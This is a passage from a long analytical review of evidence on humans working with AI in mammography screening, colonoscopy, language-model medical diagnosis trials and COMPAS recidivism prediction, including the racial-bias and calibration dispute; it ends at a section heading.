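The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but based on the published rates, there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 instead of 93). If the AI had mainly helped radiologists find cancers that would otherwise have appeared within two years, these two differences should be closer. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing tumours that would have caused symptoms much later or never, and some may reflect chance differences between the groups. Finding slow-growing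 tumours raises sensitivity, which is the share of all cancers found that were found at screening (338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without).

Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. But screening with AI also found 21 more invasive cancers of the molecular types with a poorer prognosis, and it did not find more of the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, so earlier treatment may help some of these women, but the trial has not shown whether fewer of them will die.

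### Why the trial could succeed where advice experiments disappoint

Most of the reduction in work came from sorting the examinations, which does not depend on how well radiologists weigh the AI's advice. Only 7% of the examinations in the AI group scored 10 and went to two radiologists. In the experiments by Gaube, Dratsch and Agarwal, the AI could improve a diagnosis only by changing a doctor's mind.

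The radiologists in the trial could also check the AI's advice. A mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look again for a mass she had overlooked. In one case, the AI circled a small mass and the woman turned out to have a cancer five millimetres across. A radiologist has no comparable way to check a 30% probability. The marks also stayed hidden at first, so she could search the whole image before they drew her attention to one part.

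The risk score had a different purpose, which Hernström and colleagues describe as introducing a "beneficial bias" by making radiologists more suspicious of examinations where cancer was common and less suspicious where it was rare. This should reduce both missed cancers and false positives when the score is right. But if a woman with cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads her examination, and the score gives that radiologist a reason to expect no cancer.

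The radiologists used their own judgment, recalling only 38.9% of the women the AI placed in the highest-risk 1%, although they were told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Eleven of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. Unlike participants in most experiments, they could also learn from the results of the women they recalled. Hernström's group suggests that they improved with practice, because the increase in cancer detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Chance could also explain that difference.

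In the trial, the AI made its own errors at the rate they occur in screening, whereas Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their test suggestions wrong. The trial is therefore better evidence of the average result of using this AI, while the experiment is better evidence of what happens when an AI fails. A hospital needs to know both, because a new scanner or a different group of patients could make a good AI fail more often.

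The trial had no AI-alone arm, so it cannot show complementary performance. It also tested the sorting, the scores and the marks together, so it is impossible to tell which of them led to more cancers being found. Hernström and colleagues note that two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, added AI to screening in different ways and found only 4% to 5% more cancers. They suggest that the software or the procedure could explain the difference. MASAI used one manufacturer's mammography machines and one company's AI, in a country that recalls few women, so other programmes may get different results.

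### Detection after AI is switched off

Doctors who use AI every day may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI marks possible growths on the live video. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised this rate by about eight percentage points.

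Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

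The study had no comparison centres without AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Patients in the later period were also younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The researchers could not adjust fully for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

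How much the drop mattered to patients is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed. Doctors found six cancers in the earlier period and eight in the later one, too few to compare. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average. After a few months with AI, they may simply have searched less carefully on the days without it, so the lower detection rate doesn't prove that they had lost a skill.

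In a reply published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this safe only if hospitals keep up doctors' ability to work without AI, and they recommend measuring performance with and without it separately. In another reply, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when they had AI, which suggests they were waiting for its marks. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that clinical trials must establish whether the effect is real.

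They also point out that a randomised trial will exaggerate the benefit of AI if doctors in the group without AI have become worse because they use it at other times. This could apply to the Swedish mammography trial, where the same radiologists read with and without AI, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. Comparing the detection rate in the group without AI with the same clinics' rate before the trial would help show whether the radiologists had become worse at reading without AI.

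## Medical diagnosis with language models

Doctors can use a language model, which produces text in reply to text, throughout a diagnosis, from the first questions to the choice of treatment. It can therefore help or mislead them at more points than software that reads mammograms, which answers one question about one image.

### The steps of a diagnosis

凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a patient who had been falling for months, had weak legs and bleeding gums, bruised easily and was losing teeth. A doctor would start with the history, which is the patient's own account of symptoms, past illnesses and habits. She would then list the diseases that could explain the symptoms. Doctors call this list a differential diagnosis, and McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, call it a cornerstone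 of medical care. Next she would order tests to tell the diseases apart, revise the list as results arrived, and choose a treatment.

Researchers gave this case to GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. The model concentrated on nerve disorders, ordered one test after another and ended with a vague diagnosis that mixed several causes. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's past gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. A vitamin C test confirmed scurvy.

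GPT-5's mistake is an example of anchoring, in which an early idea influences all the reasoning that follows. Doctors anchor too, and a model can either lead a doctor to adopt its early idea or help her abandon her own.

While a doctor takes a patient's history, a language model can suggest a question she forgot, such as what the patient eats. It can also repeat errors already in the record, such as an earlier doctor's wrong diagnosis, and the next doctor may mistake the repetition for a second opinion. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a test of 20 language models, which accepted false medical information more often when it appeared in realistic discharge notes than when it appeared in social media conversations.

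The list of possible diagnoses can depend on the order of the facts. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, GPT-4 always listed pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, when the case description began with the patient coughing up blood. When the description began with the patient's chronic lung disease, GPT-4 listed pulmonary embolism only 26% of the time. Pulmonary embolism is dangerous, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* names it among the diseases that family doctors are especially likely to diagnose late or miss.

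GPT-4 dates from 2023, but newer models have also been weaker at listing possible diagnoses. Rao and colleagues found in April 2026 that leading models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at producing the list, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). M3 Global Research adds that the models tended to settle on one disease too early when several were possible. Models are therefore less reliable when a doctor asks for ideas at the start of a case.

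A test is useful only if its result would differ between the possible diagnoses, so if a model's list of diagnoses omits scurvy, the list gives no reason to order a vitamin C test. When results come in, a model can help by pointing out findings that the leading diagnosis does not explain. For instance, a nerve disorder might explain weak legs but not bleeding gums.

### How researchers score written cases

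Most trials use vignettes, short written cases usually based on real patients. The simplest score is whether the doctor's final diagnosis is correct. But a doctor can guess correctly, or reason well and still choose the wrong one of two likely diseases.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) scored doctors' reasoning as well as their diagnoses. The doctors named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps.

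| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Each of three diagnoses, if plausible | 1 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 0 to 2 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 0 to 2 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 for the best answer, 1 for a plausible or too general one |
| Next steps | 0 to 2 |

The published percentages are consistent with a scale of 19 points per case. Only two of those points are for the final diagnosis, so a doctor could get it wrong and still score almost 90%. A trial that uses this scale mostly measures how well doctors explain their reasoning, and its scores cannot be compared with percentages of correct diagnoses.

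Two doctors graded each answer without knowing which group the participant was in, and discussed it if their scores differed by more than 10%. Goh's group also replaced phrases that would reveal the diagnosis. For example, they described "livedo reticularis", a skin pattern linked to particular diseases, as a purple, red, lacy rash. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

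### The 2024 trial of GPT-4

Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to use their usual reference sources with or without GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour to complete up to six cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), or less than half a point per case on a 19-point scale. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

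The comparison favoured the AI, although the doctors may still have had excellent advice available and failed to use it. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds, while nine of the 25 doctors with access had used it at most once before. The result for GPT-4 alone also came from only three runs through six cases. Its estimated lead over doctors without AI was 16 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

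Doctors may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. A two-stage design would have shown how often doctors whose first diagnosis was wrong saw the right one and rejected it.

### Later trials and the average effect

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) reports a better result from a later trial, in which 92 doctors worked through five patient-management cases and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain may have come from thinking longer. Managing a patient often involves weighing several acceptable options, and a model's list of considerations may help more with that than with finding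 a single correct diagnosis.

Tretow and colleagues (2026) pooled 42 studies, published between January 2020 and June 2026, that compared doctors with and without a language model. According to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), diagnostic accuracy improved by 0.22 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27). A randomly chosen doctor with a model would therefore do better than a randomly chosen doctor without one about 56% of the time.

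The 2024 trial is consistent with this average. Its planners assumed that scores would have a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so a gain of 0.22 standard deviations would be about 3.6 points, well inside the trial's confidence interval. The trial recruited enough doctors to detect a difference of eight points, so it could have missed a gain of that size. Many small trials could likewise report "no significant effect" even if the models gave doctors a small benefit.

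The average poorly predicts results at any one hospital, since results varied greatly between specialties and models. Most of the studies were preprints or simulations, and the older ones tested models much weaker than today's. The pooled comparison was only with doctors working alone, so it cannot show whether doctors and models together do better than either alone.

A trial called ALLIANCE tested Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic support system built on language models. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes the trial, in which Kremer and colleagues gave complex rheumatology cases to 82 doctors from seven hospitals. The doctors first answered unaided. Then one group consulted the software and the other used conventional search tools.

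| | With certified AI | With conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first-choice diagnosis before | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis after | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Accuracy rose by half after doctors used the AI, but it rose just as much in the control group, where doctors looked the case up elsewhere. Without that group, the trial would have looked like a success.

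Saving nearly two minutes per case without losing accuracy is still useful to a busy clinic. Doctors using the software made about as many mistakes per case as the others, which counts against Yesil Science's argument that it merely speeds up confident mistakes. The more serious concern is that they rated the quality of the support much higher even though it made them no more accurate. A hospital that surveyed its staff would probably conclude that the software had improved their diagnoses.

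In real clinics, doctors may also stop consulting the AI. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, a system made of several language models, in an emergency department. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but the share of doctors using the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average whether or not their unit had it. The odds that a doctor would open the software fell by 28% with each hour on shift. If that rate held for eight hours, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start would have about a 7% chance at the end.

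### Trials with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, isolated the effect of a model's errors on doctors' diagnoses, which average accuracy does not show. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

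Because both groups had the same cases and the same kind of help, a difference in their scores measures how much the errors lowered performance. The study would need a third group, working without AI, to show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The doctors may also have been more suspicious than they would be at work, because the advice contained errors in half the cases.

Experience appears to protect doctors from wrong AI advice in some settings. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, in which family doctors and laypeople judged images of skin with AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that when the AI was wrong, fluent explanations lowered the laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while the doctors' accuracy held steady. Medical students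 deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The doctors could check the advice independently by looking at the skin and comparing it with patients they had treated.

### Doctors who saw the evidence against the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) invented a disease and a drug so that doctors would have no independent knowledge to rely on. They tested whether the doctors would notice from their own patients' results that an AI was wrong. The experiment concerned treatment, the step after diagnosis.

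The 223 doctors, recruited through Prolific, took part in one of two experiments. Each saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". For each one, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had healed. At the end, each doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

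The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients in each group healed with the drug and 20% healed without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% healed with or without the drug, so it had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Lowly sensitive" | Correct rating |
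|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' choices made the labels look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would heal, but only about 14 of the 30 others, because fewer of them received the drug. To discover the error, a doctor had to compare the treated patients in the two groups. If the doctors had treated the second group as often as the first, about five more of its patients would have healed.

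The evidence in the second experiment was easier to interpret. On average, doctors left about 25 patients untreated and would have seen about 18 of them heal anyway, the same proportion as among the patients they treated. Even so, the doctors believed that the drug worked. The AI label added about 20 points to their rating of the drug, but it cannot fully explain this mistaken belief, because they gave the drug a rating of 47 even for patients the AI had classified as unlikely to benefit. People readily credit a treatment when most patients get better on their own.

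Doctors who rated the AI as more reliable, or who were more positive about AI in general, did not follow the labels significantly more. This is another reason not to use a trust questionnaire to predict reliance.

Some deference to the AI was reasonable, because a doctor facing an unknown disease has little else to go on and nobody had told the participants whether the AI had been validated. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* acknowledges that the experiments cannot fully separate a failure to learn from sensible reliance on a classification system. The treatment figures are also averages over all patients, so they do not show whether doctors followed the labels less towards the end. But the doctors gave their final ratings after 60 results, when they had enough information to doubt the AI.

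Neither experiment included doctors who saw no labels or who believed that a human had assigned the labels, so the results do not show that doctors defer to AI in particular. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 among internet users who were not told that the classification came from an AI. In a clinic, doctors also know the patient's history and have more than two options, so the size of the effect may differ there. But a wrong classification can probably still create misleading evidence that it was right, by changing which patients get treated.

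### Microsoft's MAI-DxO study

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science* and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, the second chooses tests, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions. After each discussion, the system asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.

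The test covered more of the diagnostic process than a vignette does. An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes how researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary, and a separate model with the full record reveals findings only when asked specific questions. If the record lacks a requested result, the software makes up one that fits the case.

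MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Doctors found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a second set of 325 more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%. 凤凰网 also gives the estimated cost of the visits and tests for the hard cases:

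| | Correct diagnosis | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 without the panel | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |

GPT-5 alone accounts for about 43 of the 47 points between the doctors and MAI-DxO, and the simulated panel added the other four. In the 2025 paper, the panel added an average of 11 points to a range of earlier models, so it may matter less for accuracy as models improve. The panel still cut the estimated cost of the tests GPT-5 ordered by about a third.

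The doctors' 36% came from conditions unlike those of ordinary medical care. Most of them were generalists, and they worked alone on cases that the journal had chosen for their difficulty. In practice, a family doctor who suspected a rare disease would refer the patient to a specialist. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the gap there was still very large, at 33 points.

The study tested the AI and doctors separately, so it cannot show how accurate a doctor would be if she used MAI-DxO. She might accept its answers and get close to 80%, or reject them and stay close to 47%. GPT-4 also did much better than doctors in the 2024 trial, yet the doctors who had access to it hardly improved. Microsoft's planned study at a Boston hospital will have patients talk to the system and compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. That will test the system on real patients, but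 it won't measure how accurate doctors are when they use it.

### Whether AI should decide some cases alone

If an AI is much more accurate than a doctor, having her review its diagnoses can easily make the result worse. In 100 of the emergency cases, the AI is wrong on 20. If the doctor's mistakes are independent of the AI's, she would have been right on about nine of those 20 and wrong on about 42 of the 80 that the AI got right. To beat the AI alone, she has to correct more errors among the nine than she introduces among the 42.

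Suppose a doctor catches half the errors she could catch, roughly the rate at which the radiologists in Gaube's experiment rejected wrong advice. She then does more harm than good if she rejects correct advice in more than one in nine of the 42 cases. The margin is even narrower on the hardest cases, where she could correct about six wrong answers but could also change about 53 correct answers to wrong ones. Real mistakes are probably not independent, since some cases are difficult for everyone, so she would have even fewer errors to catch.

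This is a strong argument, and people who appeal to human oversight do not answer it, because they assume the reviewer improves the outcome. Review also takes doctors' time. A patient who would otherwise wait months for an appointment might be better off with an AI's diagnosis today than a doctor's diagnosis later.

One objection to the accuracy figures is that they come from artificial tasks. Goh and colleagues warned against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in each vignette. MAI-DxO partly meets this objection because it chooses its own questions. But it questioned software that held a complete record, whereas a frightened or confused patient may leave out a fact needed for the diagnosis.

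Similar doubts apply to a study by Brodeur and colleagues, published in Science in April 2026, in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed doctors, including on records from real emergency patients, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objects that the task was to write a list of diagnoses as a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. allenlimd notes in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that five of the six experiments compared the model with doctors from earlier studies. youcanknowthings points out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that the emergency experiment compared the model with two doctors, neither of whom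 works in emergency medicine. These objections give good reason to doubt the exact size of the AI's lead, but weaker reason to doubt that it exists, since several studies with different cases and models have found one.

A hospital cannot tell from an AI's average accuracy which cases to hand over to it. An AI that is right 80% of the time might be right about nearly every bladder infection but only half of all unexplained fevers. Adam Rodman, a doctor who worked on the o1 study, told NPR that the model would probably have been less impressive with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). Before it could safely let an AI decide any cases alone, a hospital would need error rates for each kind of case, weighted by the harm the errors cause.

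Doctors may also learn to use the advice better. The gain of 6.5 points in the patient management trial shows that a model can help them, and almost all the trials tested people with little practice. If training led doctors to catch a larger share of errors and reject a smaller share of good advice, the calculation above could favour review. No trial has yet shown this for a model that outperforms its users by as much as MAI-DxO does.

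The o1 study's researchers told NPR that their findings do not support replacing doctors, and called for prospective trials. A supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) likewise concludes that existing comparisons do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. These conclusions fairly describe the evidence on AI alone, but the evidence that a doctor's review makes a very accurate AI safer is no stronger.

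Hospitals can gather the missing evidence on diagnostic AI without leaving patients unprotected. In a feasibility study of Google's AMIE, 98 patients discussed their symptoms with the AI from home before an appointment, while a doctor supervised every conversation live. A larger trial could have the AI and a doctor independently record a diagnosis, then randomly assign whether the treating doctor sees the AI's answer. If researchers followed the patients long enough to establish what was wrong, they could compare how accurately doctors alone, doctors with the AI and the AI alone diagnosed each kind of case.

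## Predicting recidivism: what laboratory experiments test

Laboratory experiments on recidivism use old records of defendants whom judges released, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. In the standard experiment, a participant reads a short profile of a defendant and predicts whether the police rearrested that person within a set time, usually two years. In experiments on advice, the participant also sees a risk score, often after making a first prediction, which they can then revise.

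### COMPAS and other risk instruments

A risk instrument is a tool that turns facts about a defendant into a risk score. Many of these experiments draw on COMPAS, a commercial instrument. Defendants answer its 137 questions after their arrest, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. One question is whether their parents have ever been to jail, and another is how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software returns a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

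Most of the answers do not affect the score. The company that makes COMPAS, formerly Northpointe and now equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk model has only six inputs and that most of the other questions concern the defendant's needs. The company publishes little about the formula, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that attempts to reconstruct it point to a simple weighted sum. Their review of risk instruments found only one in use that relies on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. These tools are therefore far simpler than the language models that doctors have tested.

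Researchers usually judge a risk instrument by its AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well it ranks people. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested got a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who was not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. An instrument with an AUC of 0.70 misranks three out of ten pairs of one rearrested and one non-rearrested defendant. The AUC doesn't show whether 30% of the people given a 30% risk are in fact rearrested, or how high the risk should be before a judge jails someone.

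### Laypeople against COMPAS

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) tested whether COMPAS predicts recidivism better than people with no legal training. For each of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 20 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether the defendant would reoffend, based on age, sex, current charge and criminal record. Each worker judged 50 defendants and learned after every answer whether it was right. Workers earned $1, plus $5 if their accuracy exceeded 65%. A second group of workers also saw the defendants' race.

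*Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2019) reports that individual workers were right 62% of the time on average, with a range from 38% to 80%. Dressel and Farid then took a majority vote of the 20 workers on each defendant. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the majority was right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%, which is no real difference. Workers who saw the defendant's race were about as accurate.

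The majority and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of the defendants. Together, these figures imply that at least one of them was right about roughly 81% of the defendants, so a person who always knew which to believe would be much more accurate than either. But no worker saw a COMPAS score, so this comparison of the human alone with the AI alone cannot show whether anyone could tell which to believe.

Dressel and Farid concluded that their results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction". equivant drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that COMPAS had matched a crowd and that crowds are known to predict well. The score for individuals is more relevant to courts, where one judge decides rather than a group of twenty. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, point out that COMPAS beat individuals by a small but statistically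 significant margin.

They also argue that the experiment helped the workers by giving them profiles that contained little besides facts that predict rearrest, and feedback that taught them how to use those facts. Bansak adds that the crowd was overconfident. The share of workers who predicted rearrest was too extreme to read as a probability, so 19 of the 20 workers predicting rearrest did not mean a 95% risk. Two ordinary statistical models using the same facts gave more reliable probabilities.

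### Feedback, base rates and extra facts

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested whether the similar accuracy of people and COMPAS depended on how Dressel and Farid had set up the task. They recruited 645 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, who made 50 predictions each. They gave feedback to a random selection of participants and varied the base rate (the share of defendants who reoffend) by asking some participants about any rearrest and others only about rearrest for a violent crime.

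| Share of predictions that were right | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Participants with feedback (last ten answers) | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Predicting "no rearrest" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

Participants without feedback predicted violent crime poorly, although the researchers repeatedly told them how rare it was. If 11 defendants in 100 are rearrested for violence, someone who judges 60 of the 100 correctly must have wrongly flagged at least 29. Feedback corrected much of this by teaching participants to predict rearrest less often. As in cancer screening, accuracy is a poor measure when the outcome is rare, since a rule that flags nobody is as accurate as COMPAS.

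Lin's group therefore also compared rankings, this time using an instrument called the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). Some participants saw only basic facts about each defendant, and others also read about ten further risk factors, such as drinking and employment. The extra facts improved a statistical model's ranking but hardly changed the participants' rankings. In one set of people on probation, 9% later went back to prison. Participants who had the extra facts but no feedback ranked 58% of these people in the riskiest half, compared with 50% expected from a random ranking. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the statistical model.

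People predicted as well as COMPAS when they had a few relevant facts, instant feedback and an outcome that occurred about half the time. Judges have thick files and almost no feedback, and they often have to predict rare outcomes. This is a good reason to expect instruments to predict better than judges, although the participants were laypeople and read only relevant facts. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record judges' risk estimates and later tell them what happened. They expect this to correct a general tendency to overestimate risk, but think improving how judges rank defendants by risk would be harder.

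Some legal commentators still cite the 2018 experiment as evidence that risk instruments are no more accurate than ordinary people, according to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*. If that were true, courts could exclude expert testimony about risk as unhelpful. The results on violent crime weaken the argument, because untrained people overestimated that risk the most.

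### The dispute over racial bias

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County with their records over the next two years, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. Among people who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants.

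Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. Its argument rests on predictive parity, meaning that a flag is equally reliable for each group. ProPublica's own figures roughly support this, since the police rearrested 63% of the black defendants COMPAS flagged and 59% of the white ones. Other researchers defended COMPAS because it is well calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same rearrest rate regardless of race.

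Both sides' figures can be right at once. Suppose a tool labels each person in two groups of 100 as high or low risk. In both groups, the police rearrest 60% of the people labeled high risk and 20% of those labeled low risk, so a label implies the same chance of rearrest for everyone who gets it. The groups differ only in how many people the tool labels high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
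| High risk | 60 people, 36 rearrested | 40 people, 24 rearrested |
| Low risk | 40 people, 8 rearrested | 60 people, 12 rearrested |
| Base rate | 44% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 24 of 56 (43%) | 16 of 64 (25%) |
| False negative rate | 8 of 44 (18%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |

A member of Group A who will not be rearrested is much more likely to be labeled high-risk than a similar member of Group B, even though the groups were treated the same. This happens because Group A has more people in the high-risk category, and 40% of the people in that category are false positives.

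Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*) / *PPV* × (1 − false negative rate)

If flagged people are rearrested at the same rate in two groups, but the groups' overall rearrest rates (their base rates) differ, the two groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In the Broward data, the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so COMPAS could not have been equal for both groups on all three measures.

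Relabelling 25 random high-risk members of Group A as low risk would equalise the false positive rates in the example. About ten of them would be false positives, so the rate would fall to 14 of 56, or 25%. But the police will rearrest the other 15, so the low-risk label would then mean a 35% chance of rearrest in Group A and 20% in Group B, and the tool would miss more than half of Group A's rearrests. Raising the cut-off for Group A would miss fewer rearrests than relabelling at random, but the labels would still mean different chances of rearrest in the two groups.

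How much each measure matters depends on a person's role and on the consequences of a high score. ProPublica quotes the view that a score can seem unbiased to a judge and biased to a defendant. A judge wants "high risk" to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would not reoffend wants the same chance as anyone else of avoiding the label. Chouldechova's analysis of harm assumes that a high score brings a stricter penalty, but she notes that some instruments direct people towards help instead, so a false positive may even benefit them.

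### Why rearrest is a biased measure

All these error rates use rearrest as the measure of reoffending. But police arrest people only for crimes they discover, or believe they have discovered, and that depends partly on where they patrol and what they look for. Holsinger and colleagues quote Dressel and Farid's statement that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. The ratio alone doesn't prove biased policing, because it doesn't show how often each group commits those offences. If the groups commit them at similar rates, though, rearrest data could greatly distort comparisons of reoffending between them.

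Suppose 40% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and the police catch three quarters of the offenders in the first and half in the second. The rearrest rates are then 30% and 20%. A tool trained on these records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as more likely to reoffend, and its predictions will look accurate when tested against the same records. If the tool gives two people a 30% risk of rearrest and is perfectly calibrated, the one from the first neighbourhood has a 40% chance of reoffending and the one from the second has a 60% chance.

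A participant who knew about the difference in policing and allowed for it would lose points. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, handled this by asking both people and AI to predict only rearrest, which they call directly observable "though highly biased". This makes the scoring fair to participants but doesn't make rearrest a better measure of crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court hearings, because courts record missed hearings themselves. Predicting them avoids much of the problem, but only when that is the risk a judge cares about.

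Records also contain plain mistakes. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found that about 4% of a sample of 400 cases were wrong.

### When participants see a score

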